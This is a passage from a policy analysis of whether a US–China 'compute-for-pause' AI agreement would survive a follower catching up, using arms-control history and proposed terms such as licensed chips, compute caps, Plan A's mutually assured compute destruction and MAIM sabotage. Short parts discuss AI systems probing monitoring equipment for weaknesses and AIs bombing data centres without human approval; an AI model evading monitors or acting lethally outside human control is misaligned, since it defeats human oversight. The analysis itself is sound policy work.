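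The Soviet government could deny having a biological weapons programme because it did not have to admit inspectors. When anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in April 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed bad meat. American officials suspected the truth but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme existed.

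The Soviet Union acted in bad faith from the start under the Biological Weapons Convention, although some Soviet officials apparently believed that the Americans were also cheating. It breached the convention covertly but never left. It had no need to leave, because staying had no disadvantages and kept the United States from developing biological weapons.

The Soviet lead in germ weapons brought no obvious strategic advantage. The United States still had nuclear weapons, and a secret weapon cannot deter anyone. A secret lead in AI could be more useful, since a government might use it for cyberattacks, weapons design or further AI research without revealing where its new abilities came from.

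### North Korea, and aid in return for a freeze

Of these agreements, the Agreed Framework of October 1994 looks most like a compute-for-pause deal. North Korea promised to freeze its plutonium programme. In return, an American-led group would supply 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year and build two nuclear power reactors, with a total capacity of about 2,000 megawatts, by a target date of 2003.

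North Korea got the negotiations by threatening to leave another agreement. In 1985 it had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars most states from acquiring nuclear weapons. In March 1993, after inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium, it gave the required three months' notice of withdrawal. It suspended the withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. A follower in an AI pause could likewise threaten to leave and ask for more chips.

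The freeze itself worked for eight years. International inspectors lived near the site at Yongbyon and confirmed that its reactor was shut down, that workers had stopped building two larger ones, and that about 8,000 spent fuel rods stayed in storage. The CIA later estimated that the two larger reactors, which North Korea never completed, could have produced about 275 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for more than 30 bombs at 8 kilograms each.

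But North Korea also acquired equipment for enriching uranium, with help from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. The United States confronted it about this in October 2002 and stopped the oil shipments soon afterwards. In December North Korea expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty with one day's notice, arguing that it had already served the rest of the three-month notice period in 1993. It then extracted enough plutonium from the stored rods for perhaps five bombs, and on 9 October 2006 it carried out its first nuclear test, which had a yield of less than a kiloton.

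People involved still disagree about North Korea's intentions. The uranium programme suggests that it never meant to give up the option of a bomb. But the Americans were years behind with the reactors. Builders poured the first concrete only in August 2002, and the reactors were never finished. A government that had hoped for better relations and electricity would also have had reason to hedge.

The fuel oil and power reactors offered to North Korea did little to help it build a bomb. Fuel oil has no use in a weapon, and reactors of the promised type are a poor source of bomb material. The danger came from what the deal left in the country, especially the spent fuel rods. Chips would be more like the rods than the oil, because a state could use them to develop AI after leaving the deal.

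India is a closer parallel for the transfer of compute. Canada supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s and the United States supplied heavy water to run the reactor, both on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from that reactor and called it a peaceful explosion. India had never signed a pause, so it was not leaving one, but the suppliers could not take back the plutonium.

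The Washington think tank CNAS (2022) distinguishes agreements that block access to a technology from bans that allow access but prohibit weapons based on it. A compute-for-pause deal goes further than the second kind because the leading state supplies the technology.

### Limits agreed near parity

The longest-lasting nuclear limits came after the weaker side had caught up. The failed 1964 proposal to freeze missiles would have preserved a large American lead. By 1972 the Soviet Union had more missiles, and the first strategic arms agreement, SALT I, froze land-based launchers at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. The Americans accepted the smaller number because they had more bombers and roughly twice as many warheads.

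Congress disliked the appearance of inferiority and asked for equal numbers in future treaties, and later treaties had them. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* notes that the START treaty of 1991 allowed each side 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed launchers, according to the Quincy Institute.

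SALT I let the Soviet Union keep catching up with the United States. It limited launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, and the Soviet Union spent the 1970s adding warheads. Many Americans came to think their country had made a bad bargain. But the Soviet Union did not leave the agreement once it had caught up. Both sides could already destroy each other, so neither could gain much from a few thousand more warheads. This is the best historical support for the idea that parity can make a pause stable, but it applies only if a lead would not be decisive.

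New START expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) attributes this largely to Russia's war in Ukraine and to American worries about China's nuclear build-up. The second reason is relevant to an AI pause between two states, because a third state that keeps developing AI can give either of them a reason to leave.

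The end of the treaty also shows how much capacity states can keep in reserve while obeying a limit. Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, writes that the United States and Russia could each field hundreds more weapons within weeks, and that their deployed forces could double within a few years. Both had kept extra warheads in storage and left room for them on their missiles. An AI pause that lets states accumulate chips would create a similar reserve, but chips might decide a race much faster than extra warheads could decide a war.

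### When the stronger party left

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences against nuclear missiles, so that neither superpower could hope to attack first and survive. President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice in December 2001, and the United States left in June 2002 because it wanted defences against smaller states such as North Korea. Russia had kept to the treaty but was much weaker than the Soviet Union had been, so it could do little in response. Russia dropped another arms treaty, START II, the day after the US withdrawal, and in 2018 it presented new weapons designed to get past American defences.

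The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 gave Iran relief from sanctions in return for limits on enriching uranium. Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000 and kept its stock of enriched uranium below 300 kilograms. It would then have needed about a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying.

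Iran waited a year and then began to exceed the limits. By 2023 it could have produced enough material for a bomb in under two weeks. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, but Perry World House says that efforts to destroy the programme and force Iran to give it up through negotiation have not succeeded so far.

Neither American exit fits the pattern of a follower that catches up and leaves. In the first, the leader left because its rival had grown weaker. In the second, a new president disliked his predecessor's deal and thought economic pressure would produce a better one. A Chinese negotiator who studied these cases would probably worry more about whether the United States would keep to a deal after its next election than about whether China could be trusted to stay.

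In August 2019, the United States left a third agreement, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. It said Russia had broken the treaty with a new missile, and America's allies agreed. American officials also complained that China had been free to build such missiles. A state with a legitimate complaint about cheating may also want to leave for other reasons.

### How often states leave, and on what terms

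Case studies concentrate on famous failures, so it helps to compare them with a count of all treaties. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) counts ratifications and exits for treaties among more than two states. From 1945 to 2004, states ratified these treaties 32,021 times and left them 1,547 times, or about one exit for every 21 ratifications. Of the 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945, 191 (3.5%) had lost at least one member.

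These figures are weak evidence about a deal between two rivals. Most of the treaties concern matters such as labour standards or trade, and some exits are routine, as when a state replaces an old convention with a newer one. Helfer also leaves out agreements between two states, which end if either one leaves. He says exits from these are much more common, and Deep Cuts' *Future Formats of Arms Control* (2025) observes that most past arms control has taken this form.

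Older treaties have also had more time to lose members. By 2004, 14% of the treaties from 1945–49 had lost at least one member, a far higher share than among recent treaties. A low exit rate in a treaty's first few years is therefore weak evidence that it will last for decades.

Some treaties let a state withdraw at any time, others only after a fixed number of years or at set intervals. Most require advance notice but no explanation. Arms control treaties are unusual in requiring a reason. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed a party to withdraw only if "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests, but each party could decide for itself whether they had. Under such a clause, a state with a poor reason for withdrawing can be embarrassed, but it can still leave.

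| Agreement | State that left | Notice required | Notice given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Japan, 1934 | Two years | Two years |
| Anglo-German Naval Agreement | Germany, 1939 | No exit clause | None |
| Test moratorium | Soviet Union, 1961 | None agreed | Two days |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | United States, 2001 | Six months | Six months |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | North Korea, 2003 | Three months | One day, plus the 89 from 1993 |
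| Iran nuclear deal | United States, 2018 | No exit clause | None, though sanctions returned in stages |

Japan and the United States gave the full notice their treaties required. Hitler and Trump left agreements even though those agreements had no exit clause. On this small sample, a notice period seems worth having, but a leader would be unwise to rely on it against a government in a hurry to leave.

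Helfer describes a trade-off in how easily a treaty should let states leave. If leaving is easy, more states will sign and they may promise more, because they can get out of a bad bargain. But they will also leave for selfish reasons, and each will invest less in a treaty it expects others to quit. If leaving is too hard, states may refuse to sign, or may stay in and cheat. In an AI pause, cheating would be harder to respond to than an open exit.

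Another solution is to sign for a limited time. In a 2001 article, *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos argues that states choose this when they are unsure who will gain most from an agreement. Her main case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Some countries without nuclear weapons feared that a permanent treaty would hold back their civilian nuclear industries, so the negotiators set a term of 25 years, after which the members would decide whether to extend it. By 1995 the members had learned how the treaty worked in practice, and they extended it indefinitely. A short first term might reassure both governments in an AI pause, although one of them might catch up before it ends.

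Helfer's data on exits also leave out threats to leave, because they exclude withdrawal notices that a state later took back, as North Korea did in 1993. States often use such threats to change an agreement they intend to stay in. A follower that announced its withdrawal from an AI pause might therefore only be bargaining, and the leader would have to decide whether to wait and find out.

### The deals that nobody signed

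A deeper problem with the record is that governments avoid agreements they expect to fail. In 1946, the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to hand nuclear technology to an international authority and destroy its weapons once inspections were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first and objected to the inspections. Under the American plan, it would have had to stop its own programme while its rival still had bombs and the knowledge to make more. The talks failed, so nobody can know whether either state would have kept the deal. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

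The record of past agreements can understate the risk of exit because leaders may have signed mostly the safer ones. Suppose leaders considered 100 possible agreements, half with a 10% chance that the follower would leave and half with a 60% chance. If they signed all 50 of the safer agreements and only 5 of the risky ones, they should expect 5 + 3 = 8 exits from 55 agreements, or about 15%. If they had signed all 100, they should have expected 35 exits. A leader who used the 15% figure to judge another risky deal would underestimate the chance of exit by a factor of four.

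A similar objection applies to treaties that states obey. In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that compliance is high largely because most treaties require little that states would not have done anyway. A compute-for-pause deal would require a great deal. It would also increase the follower's power, which few past agreements were meant to do.

Selection can make the record look too dangerous as well as too safe. Japan in 1922 and Germany in 1935 signed limits that many of their officers resented, and writers on arms control return to such cases because they ended badly. Agreements that worked get less attention. The two biases may not cancel out, so the historical cases are better evidence of how states leave agreements than of how often they would.

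### The 50% estimate

The AI Futures Project's supplement to *AI 2040* on how the deal might fail gives a 50% chance of breakdown or serious decline within ten years. This estimate is one author's personal judgment.

Speaking only for himself in *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander (2026) notes that START and New START together lasted a few decades, while the Iran deal "barely made it two years". He concludes that a slowdown should achieve its purpose within a decade or two, because a longer one would probably fall apart first.

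A rough count of ten well-known agreements gives a similar figure. Five failed or degraded badly within ten years: the Anglo-German Naval Agreement, the test moratorium, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Agreed Framework and the Iran deal. The other five lasted longer: the Washington Naval Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, START and New START. The exact match with 50% is a coincidence, since adding the partial test ban of 1963, which has lasted, or SALT II, which the Senate never ratified, would change the count.

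Four of the five agreements that lasted were between two superpowers that had roughly equal nuclear arsenals and could monitor each other. Most of the five that failed were between unequal states or had no inspections. The Iran deal had excellent inspections but very unequal parties. A pause that began with a large gap in compute would more closely resemble the agreements that failed. One that began near parity might have a better than 50% chance of lasting, but the leader would then have little left to trade.

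The estimate is also for ten years, and many proposed pauses are shorter. If the risk of breakdown were the same every year, a 50% chance over ten years would mean about 6.7% a year, 19% over three years and 29% over five. In the earlier example, the leader could accept a 40% chance of exit if the risk of catastrophe in a race was 40%, but only a 7% chance if that risk was 30%. It could therefore accept a five-year pause in the first case and barely a one-year pause in the second, even if every breakdown took the worst form. The risk of breakdown would probably change over time, though. It might be low while the follower was still waiting for its chips and rise as the follower drew level.

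### Which cases fit

The table compares each case with the definition of catch-up and exit.

| Case | Behind at the start | Agreement narrowed the gap | Left openly | Left because it was stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1922–36 | Yes | Somewhat | Yes | Partly |
| Germany under Versailles | Yes | No, it rearmed by cheating | Yes | Partly |
| Germany, 1935–39 | Yes | Very little | Yes | No |
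| Soviet Union, 1958–61 | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Probably not |
| Soviet Union, germ weapons | Yes | Yes | No | Did not leave |
| North Korea, 1994–2003 | Yes | No, the freeze slowed it | Yes | Probably not |
| United States, 2002 and 2018 | No | No | Yes | Already stronger |

Japan is the closest match to a state that accepts a pause, catches up and then leaves, though a loose one. The naval treaties held back a richer rival, Japan gained ground, and it left when the other powers refused it parity. But it left with about 70% of American naval strength, under officers who had always opposed the limits, and the United States then outbuilt it. The leader in an AI race might not have as long to respond as the United States, which had seven years between Japan's notice of withdrawal and Pearl Harbor.

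The Soviet Union's resumption of nuclear testing in 1961 is only loosely similar to leaving a compute-for-pause deal after catching up, since the Soviet Union was still behind, but it is the best warning of how quickly a prepared state can move. North Korea's agreement resembles such a deal more in its terms than in its outcome, because the aid did not produce the bomb. Germany secretly violated the Treaty of Versailles, and the Soviet Union secretly violated the Biological Weapons Convention. The American withdrawals show that the follower also faces a risk, because the leader may leave the deal.

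In these cases, no leading state supplied the weapon's main ingredient to a rival that then caught up during a pause and left. That may be because the danger is small, or because no leading state has been willing to sign such a deal.

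## Treaty terms that make leaving unprofitable

Few past arms agreements gave the weaker state anything it could later use to race, but a compute-for-pause deal does. Its terms therefore have to limit what the follower can take with it when it leaves, or make it lose something by leaving. In the worked example with a 30% risk of catastrophe, a small change of either kind is enough. The follower stays if it would lose more than 2% of the value of a safe victory by leaving, or if its chance of winning a race after catching up is below about 46%.

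The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, argued in May that the United States should reject any "chips for safety" deal, as it did in 2024, while still talking to China about the most extreme risks. Such a deal would ease chip controls in return for stronger Chinese safety measures, which would give the United States less than a verified pause would. The case for refusing is strongest when the follower would keep the chips whatever it did, and several of the terms below are meant to prevent that.

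### Chips in instalments

The leader can deliver chips in batches and stop if the follower breaks the rules or gives notice that it will leave. A follower that leaves early then gets only some of the chips, which weakens the premise that the gap closes.

Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and promises to raise the follower's compute from 10 units to 100 in nine yearly deliveries. The table uses Gan's square-root rule for research speed, treats each state's chance of winning as proportional to that speed, and leaves out everything except compute. Staying in the pause is worth 4 to the follower, as before.

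| Follower's compute | Its chance of winning a race | Value of leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 24% | 2.7 |
| 40 units | 39% | 3.6 |
| 70 units | 46% | 3.95 |
| 80 units | 47% | 4.04 |
| 100 units | 50% | 4.2 |

Leaving becomes more profitable than staying after the seventh delivery, but a follower that expects two more would wait for them and leave with 4.2 instead of 4.04. Instalments therefore tend to postpone an exit until the leader has nothing left to withhold. A leader that mainly wants time might accept that, since the pause would have lasted nine years.

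To prevent the exit, the leader has to stop deliveries at about 70 units. That limit applies to all of the follower's compute, so the leader would have to cut deliveries as the follower's own chip industry grew, and the deal would become less attractive to the follower each year. Alternatively, because AI chips become outdated within several years, the leader could promise replacements for as long as the pause lasts. A follower that left would then own ageing chips, though this would matter little if the race were over in months.

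### Hosted access instead of sales

If the follower rents compute instead of buying it, it doesn't keep that compute when it leaves, but renting doesn't take away its other gains. Leaving is worth 2.7 to a follower with 10 units of its own and 40 rented ones, and would be worth 3.7 if it had bought the 40.

The threat to switch off the compute is credible because the host would lose little more than the rent by carrying it out. The threat is less credible if the data centres are in a third country, whose government might want to keep a large customer.

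A bigger problem is that the follower may refuse to depend on its rival. When Washington allowed sales of an earlier Nvidia chip, the H20, Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* pointed out that the hope of keeping China dependent on American technology conflicted with Beijing's drive for self-reliance. In September 2025 China's internet regulator again told Chinese companies not to buy Nvidia chips, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*. Chinese companies do rent restricted chips in Southeast Asia, but their government may not be willing to let the country's whole AI industry depend on computing power that the United States could cut off.

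*Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) suggests why refusing could be rational. In its model, a declining power can start a trade war before a rising power becomes too strong. If the rising power removes its trade barriers, the declining power has more to gain from such a war, and the rising power cannot rely on its promises of restraint. The rising power may therefore keep the barriers, even though they reduce trade for both sides. Economists call this a hold-up problem. Likewise, if China moved its AI industry into American data centres, Washington would gain a powerful threat to use in later disputes over tariffs or Taiwan.

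The leader could offer something other than compute. Scher and Thiergart imagine a crisis in which China threatens war unless the United States slows its AI development, and the two then agree to monitoring that falls mostly on American companies. China might also get access to the previous generation of American models, or a direct share of the economic gains. Money and older models would do much less than chips to help a follower race, although the follower could still learn something from the models through distillation.

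### Chips that need renewed permission

The follower could own the chips and keep them at home, but would need the leader's permission to run them. Each chip would contain a security circuit and a licence with an expiry date. Before the licence expired, the leader would send a new one, signed with a secret cryptographic key. The circuit would check the signature and let the chip keep running. Without a valid licence, the chip would stop.

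This has the same purpose as hosting but gives the follower physical possession, so its engineers can spend years trying to defeat the lock.

The length of the licence also matters, because a follower that left the day after a renewal could use its chips at full power until the licence ran out. Thirty days might be acceptable if a race would last a year, but after several years of stockpiling, the decisive part might take two weeks or less, by the faster of the earlier estimates. Daily licences would solve that problem, but a broken connection or an angry official could then stop much of the follower's economy overnight. The leader would lose almost nothing by withholding a licence, so the follower would have good reason to fear being cut off during an unrelated quarrel.

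### Caps on compute

A treaty can cap how much compute a state uses for training or how much it owns. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a cap on training compute in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction.

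Their agreement forbids training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility. At the efficiency assumed earlier for the H200, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10²² operations and five years to reach 10²⁴. A small hidden cluster would therefore be little use for a forbidden run unless training methods improved a great deal, and the agreement also restricts research that could improve them.

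The upper threshold is below the training compute of some existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Neither a follower at that level nor the leader could use larger training runs to change the gap between them.

Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". They accept this because they consider a race more dangerous. They also think the lead is short, estimating that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone. If only the United States and China paused, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years, so they want the agreement to cover every country. The United States would thus be giving up a lead that it would also lose by pausing alone, though it could have kept one by racing.

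A cap on training does much less to stop a state from leaving and then racing. The agreement tracks new chips and sends them to monitored data centres, but does not stop the stock from growing. The 750,000 H200s that Washington cleared for Chinese buyers could in principle perform 10²⁴ operations in about an hour. Once a state withdrew and expelled the inspectors, the old cap would not slow it down.

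The terms also become more intrusive if governments wait. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers a regime based on this agreement that would let people keep using existing AI systems, because they are not catastrophically dangerous. If developers built catastrophically dangerous systems, inspectors would also have to monitor their use, even on clusters too small to train them. A state that left after that point could do damage with a model it already had.

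A cap on the chips themselves could also deter a state from leaving, by giving the leader enough time to respond. If compute doubled once a year instead of every six months, the pause in Gan's model could probably hold past month 30 rather than failing after month 18.9.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A proposed a variant that would let algorithms improve but tightly restrict the supply of compute, and guessed that in many cases this restriction alone would delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years. Another participant ranked the variant among about five plans that could compete with the published one. But a follower that wants compute in return for pausing is unlikely to accept a tight cap unless it first gets a large delivery, which would shorten the window on the first day.

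### How Plan A would undo the catch-up

Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, instead lets compute grow enormously but tries to make the growth reversible. The group recommends it through a story that runs to 2040. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, lists the plan's four principles: buy time, publish all AI research, spread AI widely, and make the progress reversible. The interview includes estimates of a 5 to 20% chance that something like Plan A happens, and about a 15% risk of total catastrophe if it does.

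The United States and China sign in 2029 and take joint control of the supply of new chips. They also locate existing chips (*Introducing Plan A* estimates about 98.5% of them) and move them to licensed data centres that each side's auditors can inspect. Companies keep training AI under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as capable as the best human experts, and use those systems to work out how to make more capable ones safe. China signs because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement.

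Plan A relies on destroying the compute. Both sides have equal capability, and a breakout in 2040 could be over in days, so the plan cannot count on the other side having time to restart.

Under mutually assured compute destruction, the United States puts its new data centres in Mongolia and China puts its new ones in Canada. Each country's chips also need regular encrypted "continue" messages from the other. If one side detects a breach, it stops sending the messages and destroys the other's new centres, and the other side does the same. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that putting the centres in third countries lets each side destroy them without bloodshed, whereas an attack on a rival's own territory could start a world war.

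Forethought compares the shares of world compute in operation in 2040 with the shares of the stored reserves, which match those from before the deal. The last column below adds China's chance of winning a race against the United States, calculated with the square-root rule and assuming both have equal knowledge.

| | United States | China | Rest of the world | US compute relative to China's | China's chance of winning |
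|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In operation, 2040 | 35% | 20% | 45% | 1.75 times | 43% |
| Stored reserves | 80% | 8% | 12% | 10 times | 24% |

If the scheme works and China leaves, China loses most of the compute advantage it gained from the deal. Leaving is then worth 2.7 to China instead of 3.8, before counting the economic damage. The rest of the world would lose even more of its share, although it had not broken the deal.

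The hosts would also have to agree. Friedman objects that Plan A treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, though they are sovereign states with their own interests. Each would be allowing one great power to build on its land and another to destroy what was built. Both would presumably want money, security guarantees and a say in the rules, as would Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which have important parts of the chip supply chain.

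### Whether anyone would carry out the destruction

In the Forethought essay, Davidson is sympathetic to Plan A but doubts that the destruction would happen in time, or at all.

Detection has to be very fast. Davidson describes how a state might break out by interfering with the monitoring, starting a secret intelligence explosion, and continually copying its model weights and research to a safe place. Even if the other side notices halfway through, the state still has its copies and a head start in rebuilding. Millions of expert-level AI systems could also search the monitoring equipment for weaknesses, so Davidson suggests building all AI systems to refuse that task.

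Destruction also has to be fast. A state that planned ahead could disable the shutdown circuits in its chips and fly in troops to defend its data centres. Davidson would forbid each country any military presence near its own sites. A third AI power would make a breakout harder to stop. If some of Europe's data centres were within China's reach and others within America's, the United States could no longer stop a European breakout alone. It would have to trust China to destroy the data centres within China's reach, and China might be working with Europe.

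Davidson worries most about whether governments would choose to punish a breach. Under nuclear deterrence, each side holds back from attacking because the other would retaliate. In Plan A, the same fear would discourage a state from punishing a breach, because its rival would then destroy its data centres. The punishing state would have to accept certain and immediate losses to its own companies and citizens. Davidson notes that Nvidia got export controls on its chips removed, and expects far stronger pressure against destroying an industry. The targets would also have to include chip factories and robots, since otherwise the state that broke out could soon rebuild. By the late 2030s, these targets could make up most of the physical economy.

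The worked example suggests that the threat is more believable against China than against the United States. If China leaves in 2040 and both sides carry out the destruction, America's chance of winning rises from 57% to 76%. That gain is worth about 1.1 to the United States, or 11% of a safe victory, before subtracting the economic loss. If the United States leaves, destroying the data centres lowers China's chance from 43% to 24%, so China would carry out the threat only if it thought this would make the race much safer. If a race on the reserves carried a 30% risk of catastrophe, a race on all the compute would have to carry a risk of about 50% for the threat to be worth carrying out, or more once China counted the damage to its economy.

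So the terms that protect the leader from a follower that catches up and leaves give the follower weak protection against the leader. A Chinese government that made this calculation might refuse to sign, or ask for larger reserves. Larger reserves would make China's threat more believable, but would also leave it with more compute if it were the one to leave.

One possible fix Davidson suggests is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. This would remove human hesitation, but it would also remove the chance for a person to notice a mistake. At the false-alarm rate in the earlier inspection example, such a system would bomb data centres by mistake about once a month. It would need to be thousands of times more accurate before either government could sensibly accept it.

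Davidson notes that even if the destruction succeeded, China would have caught up in algorithms and probably in chip technology, and that it has a larger industrial base to rebuild with. In the worked example, China's chance of winning rises only slightly, from 20% before the deal to 24% based on the reserves, but the 24% figure leaves out how quickly each country could replace what it had lost. Davidson considers Chinese dominance a very bad outcome, but still thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by more than it increases the risk of Chinese dominance.

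### Who settles a dispute

States may also leave a deal because they disagree about what it forbids. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes Plan A for leaving such disputes to the two presidents and cites an episode set in 2031. In that episode, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while it works. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it, and the presidents argue until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that covers both countries.

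The critique contrasts this with the World Trade Organization, whose dispute procedures are meant to produce results that a pure contest of strength would not. It also argues that the gap is probably not an oversight, because with only two main parties, a tie-breaking rule that suited the United States would probably be unacceptable to China, and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote. The agreement by Scher and colleagues has a similar weakness, because its Executive Council starts with the United States and China as its only members.

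A Plan A co-author replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better design. The critic answered that governments would be reluctant to sign because a state might trigger the destruction of everyone's AI chips for its own advantage. China could gain from this, for example, if its economy came to depend less on the chips than America's did. Nuclear deterrence also has a clear warning signal because radar can detect missiles, whereas the signal for a dangerous AI project might be a panel of experts who disagree.

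In an interview, Kokotajlo says he expects Plan A to work more like the cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War than like a treaty that two governments sign and then carry out separately. Hundreds of officials would be in constant contact and would settle many technical questions before they reached the presidents. But the wartime allies had a common enemy, and their cooperation ended soon after they defeated it. The common threat under Plan A would be dangerous AI, so a government that came to think AI was safe might leave.

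A dispute procedure would make a state's reason for leaving easier to judge, though it would not make leaving less profitable. If a panel that the parties had agreed on ruled that a training method was dangerous, a state that left over the ruling would find it harder to present its exit as an honest disagreement.

### Throttling and restored export controls

A leader can also threaten penalties outside the treaty. Whether these deter the follower from leaving depends on their size and on how likely the follower thinks the leader is to impose them. In the worked example, the expected penalty has to exceed 0.2, so if the follower sees only a one-in-four chance that the leader will act, the penalty itself has to exceed 0.8.

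Goldstein and Salib's October 2026 article, subtitled "Trade Throttling for Pacing", proposes using the threat of throttling to bring China into a deal. A threat to resume throttling could also help keep China in the deal.

The threat is fairly believable before a deal, because many in Washington want to hold back Chinese AI anyway. For the same reason, China may doubt that agreeing would make the United States stop. After a compute-for-pause deal, the threat is weaker because the follower already has the chips.

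Suppose the follower has 50 units of compute when it leaves and the leader has 100. If restored controls stop the follower's growth and the leader's compute doubles in six months, the ratio goes from 2:1 to 4:1, and the follower's chance of winning falls from 41% to 33%. Because the gap takes months to widen, the controls would hurt the follower in a race that lasted a year but have almost no effect within a week.

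These terms would work best against a follower that could not replace imported chips. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* says that Huawei was expected to make only 750,000 of its newest AI chips in a year, with less than 1% of the computing capacity that its American competitors produced. China also depends on foreign companies for advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. A long pause would give China time to reduce both weaknesses.

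American policy since 2025 gives China reason to doubt that Washington would restore controls and keep them. In August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and the chipmaker AMD resume sales to China in return for 15% of the revenue, after first asking for 20%. By December it had approved sales of the more capable H200. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) describes these deals. A revenue share gives the US Treasury, as well as the chipmakers, a financial reason to keep sales going.

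The policy then changed several more times. In January 2026 Washington moved to case-by-case licences for certain advanced chips, and weeks later it imposed a 25% tariff on some of them, according to CEPA, another Washington think tank. Washington also allowed the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC to ship American chipmaking tools to its factories in China. The November rule on overseas data centres tightened controls. In December Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described a choice between deal-making with China and firm enforcement, but called a middle path more likely than either.

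China can also retaliate against American controls. On 30 October 2025 Washington suspended a rule that extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies, and Beijing paused its own restrictions on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025) calls this a freeze-for-freeze agreement. Washington Examiner's *The missing half of Trump's AI strategy* (2026) reported that in June 2026, after the Pentagon blacklisted dozens of Chinese companies, China put 10 American companies on its export control list and barred government purchases from nearly 50. A president deciding whether to punish China for leaving the deal would have to expect similar retaliation.

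The controls may not work well even if Washington restores them. *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* (Bloomfield and Gordon, 2026) argues that important technology leaks to China despite them, and that they weaken American companies' incentive to invest.

Congress could make the threat more believable by writing the penalties into law in advance, so that controls returned automatically when the follower gave formal notice of withdrawal. The Iran deal had a similar mechanism, which let any participant restore United Nations sanctions without risking a veto. But one of them had to start the process, and Britain, France and Germany did so only in August 2025, six years after Iran began to exceed the limits. An automatic law would avoid that delay, although it would not cover a state that stopped complying without giving notice.

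### Threatened sabotage

The most drastic threat is to sabotage the AI projects of a state that leaves. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, argued that states would come to deter one another this way, a situation they called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. A state that saw a rival moving towards dominance could secretly degrade the rival's training runs or, at the extreme, attack its data centres. To keep this stable, they recommended clear steps of escalation, data centres far from cities, and more openness about what happens inside them.

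*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* separates this argument's prediction that states will sabotage rival AI projects from its claim that they should. The reason for the second claim is that if no country can build superintelligence alone, AI has to develop on terms that the main powers at least tacitly accept. If both claims are right, a follower that left a pause would gain little from its new chips.

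Unlike restored controls, sabotage could also protect the follower, China, against an American exit from the deal. China does not need as much compute as the United States to damage an American data centre.

Again, a government might not carry out the threat. An open attack on a data centre inside China would be an act of war against a nuclear power, possibly in response to nothing more than a lawful withdrawal from a treaty. Soon after an exit, the stakes would probably seem too low to justify an attack. The threat would be more believable if superintelligence looked close, because a government that feared for its country's survival might accept even a risk of nuclear war, but by then it might have only days to decide and no clear evidence.

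Covert sabotage is easier to carry out because a government can deny it. But it may delay a project by only a few weeks, and a state that mistakes it for a technical fault won't learn that racing leads to sabotage. *To MAIM or not to MAIM* quotes a critic who calls the idea "fundamentally unstable", partly because it would involve more competitors than Cold War deterrence did. If a third country sabotaged a project, the victim might blame its treaty partner and retaliate, even though the partner had kept its word.

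Mutually assured compute destruction is meant to solve some of these problems by agreeing on the targets beforehand and putting them outside both countries. This probably makes an attack less likely to start a war, but someone must still decide to destroy valuable property on uncertain evidence.

### Which premise each remedy weakens

The table shows which of the first four premises each remedy weakens. The fifth premise, that the leader foresees an exit and refuses to sign, fails if the leader trusts the remedies enough.

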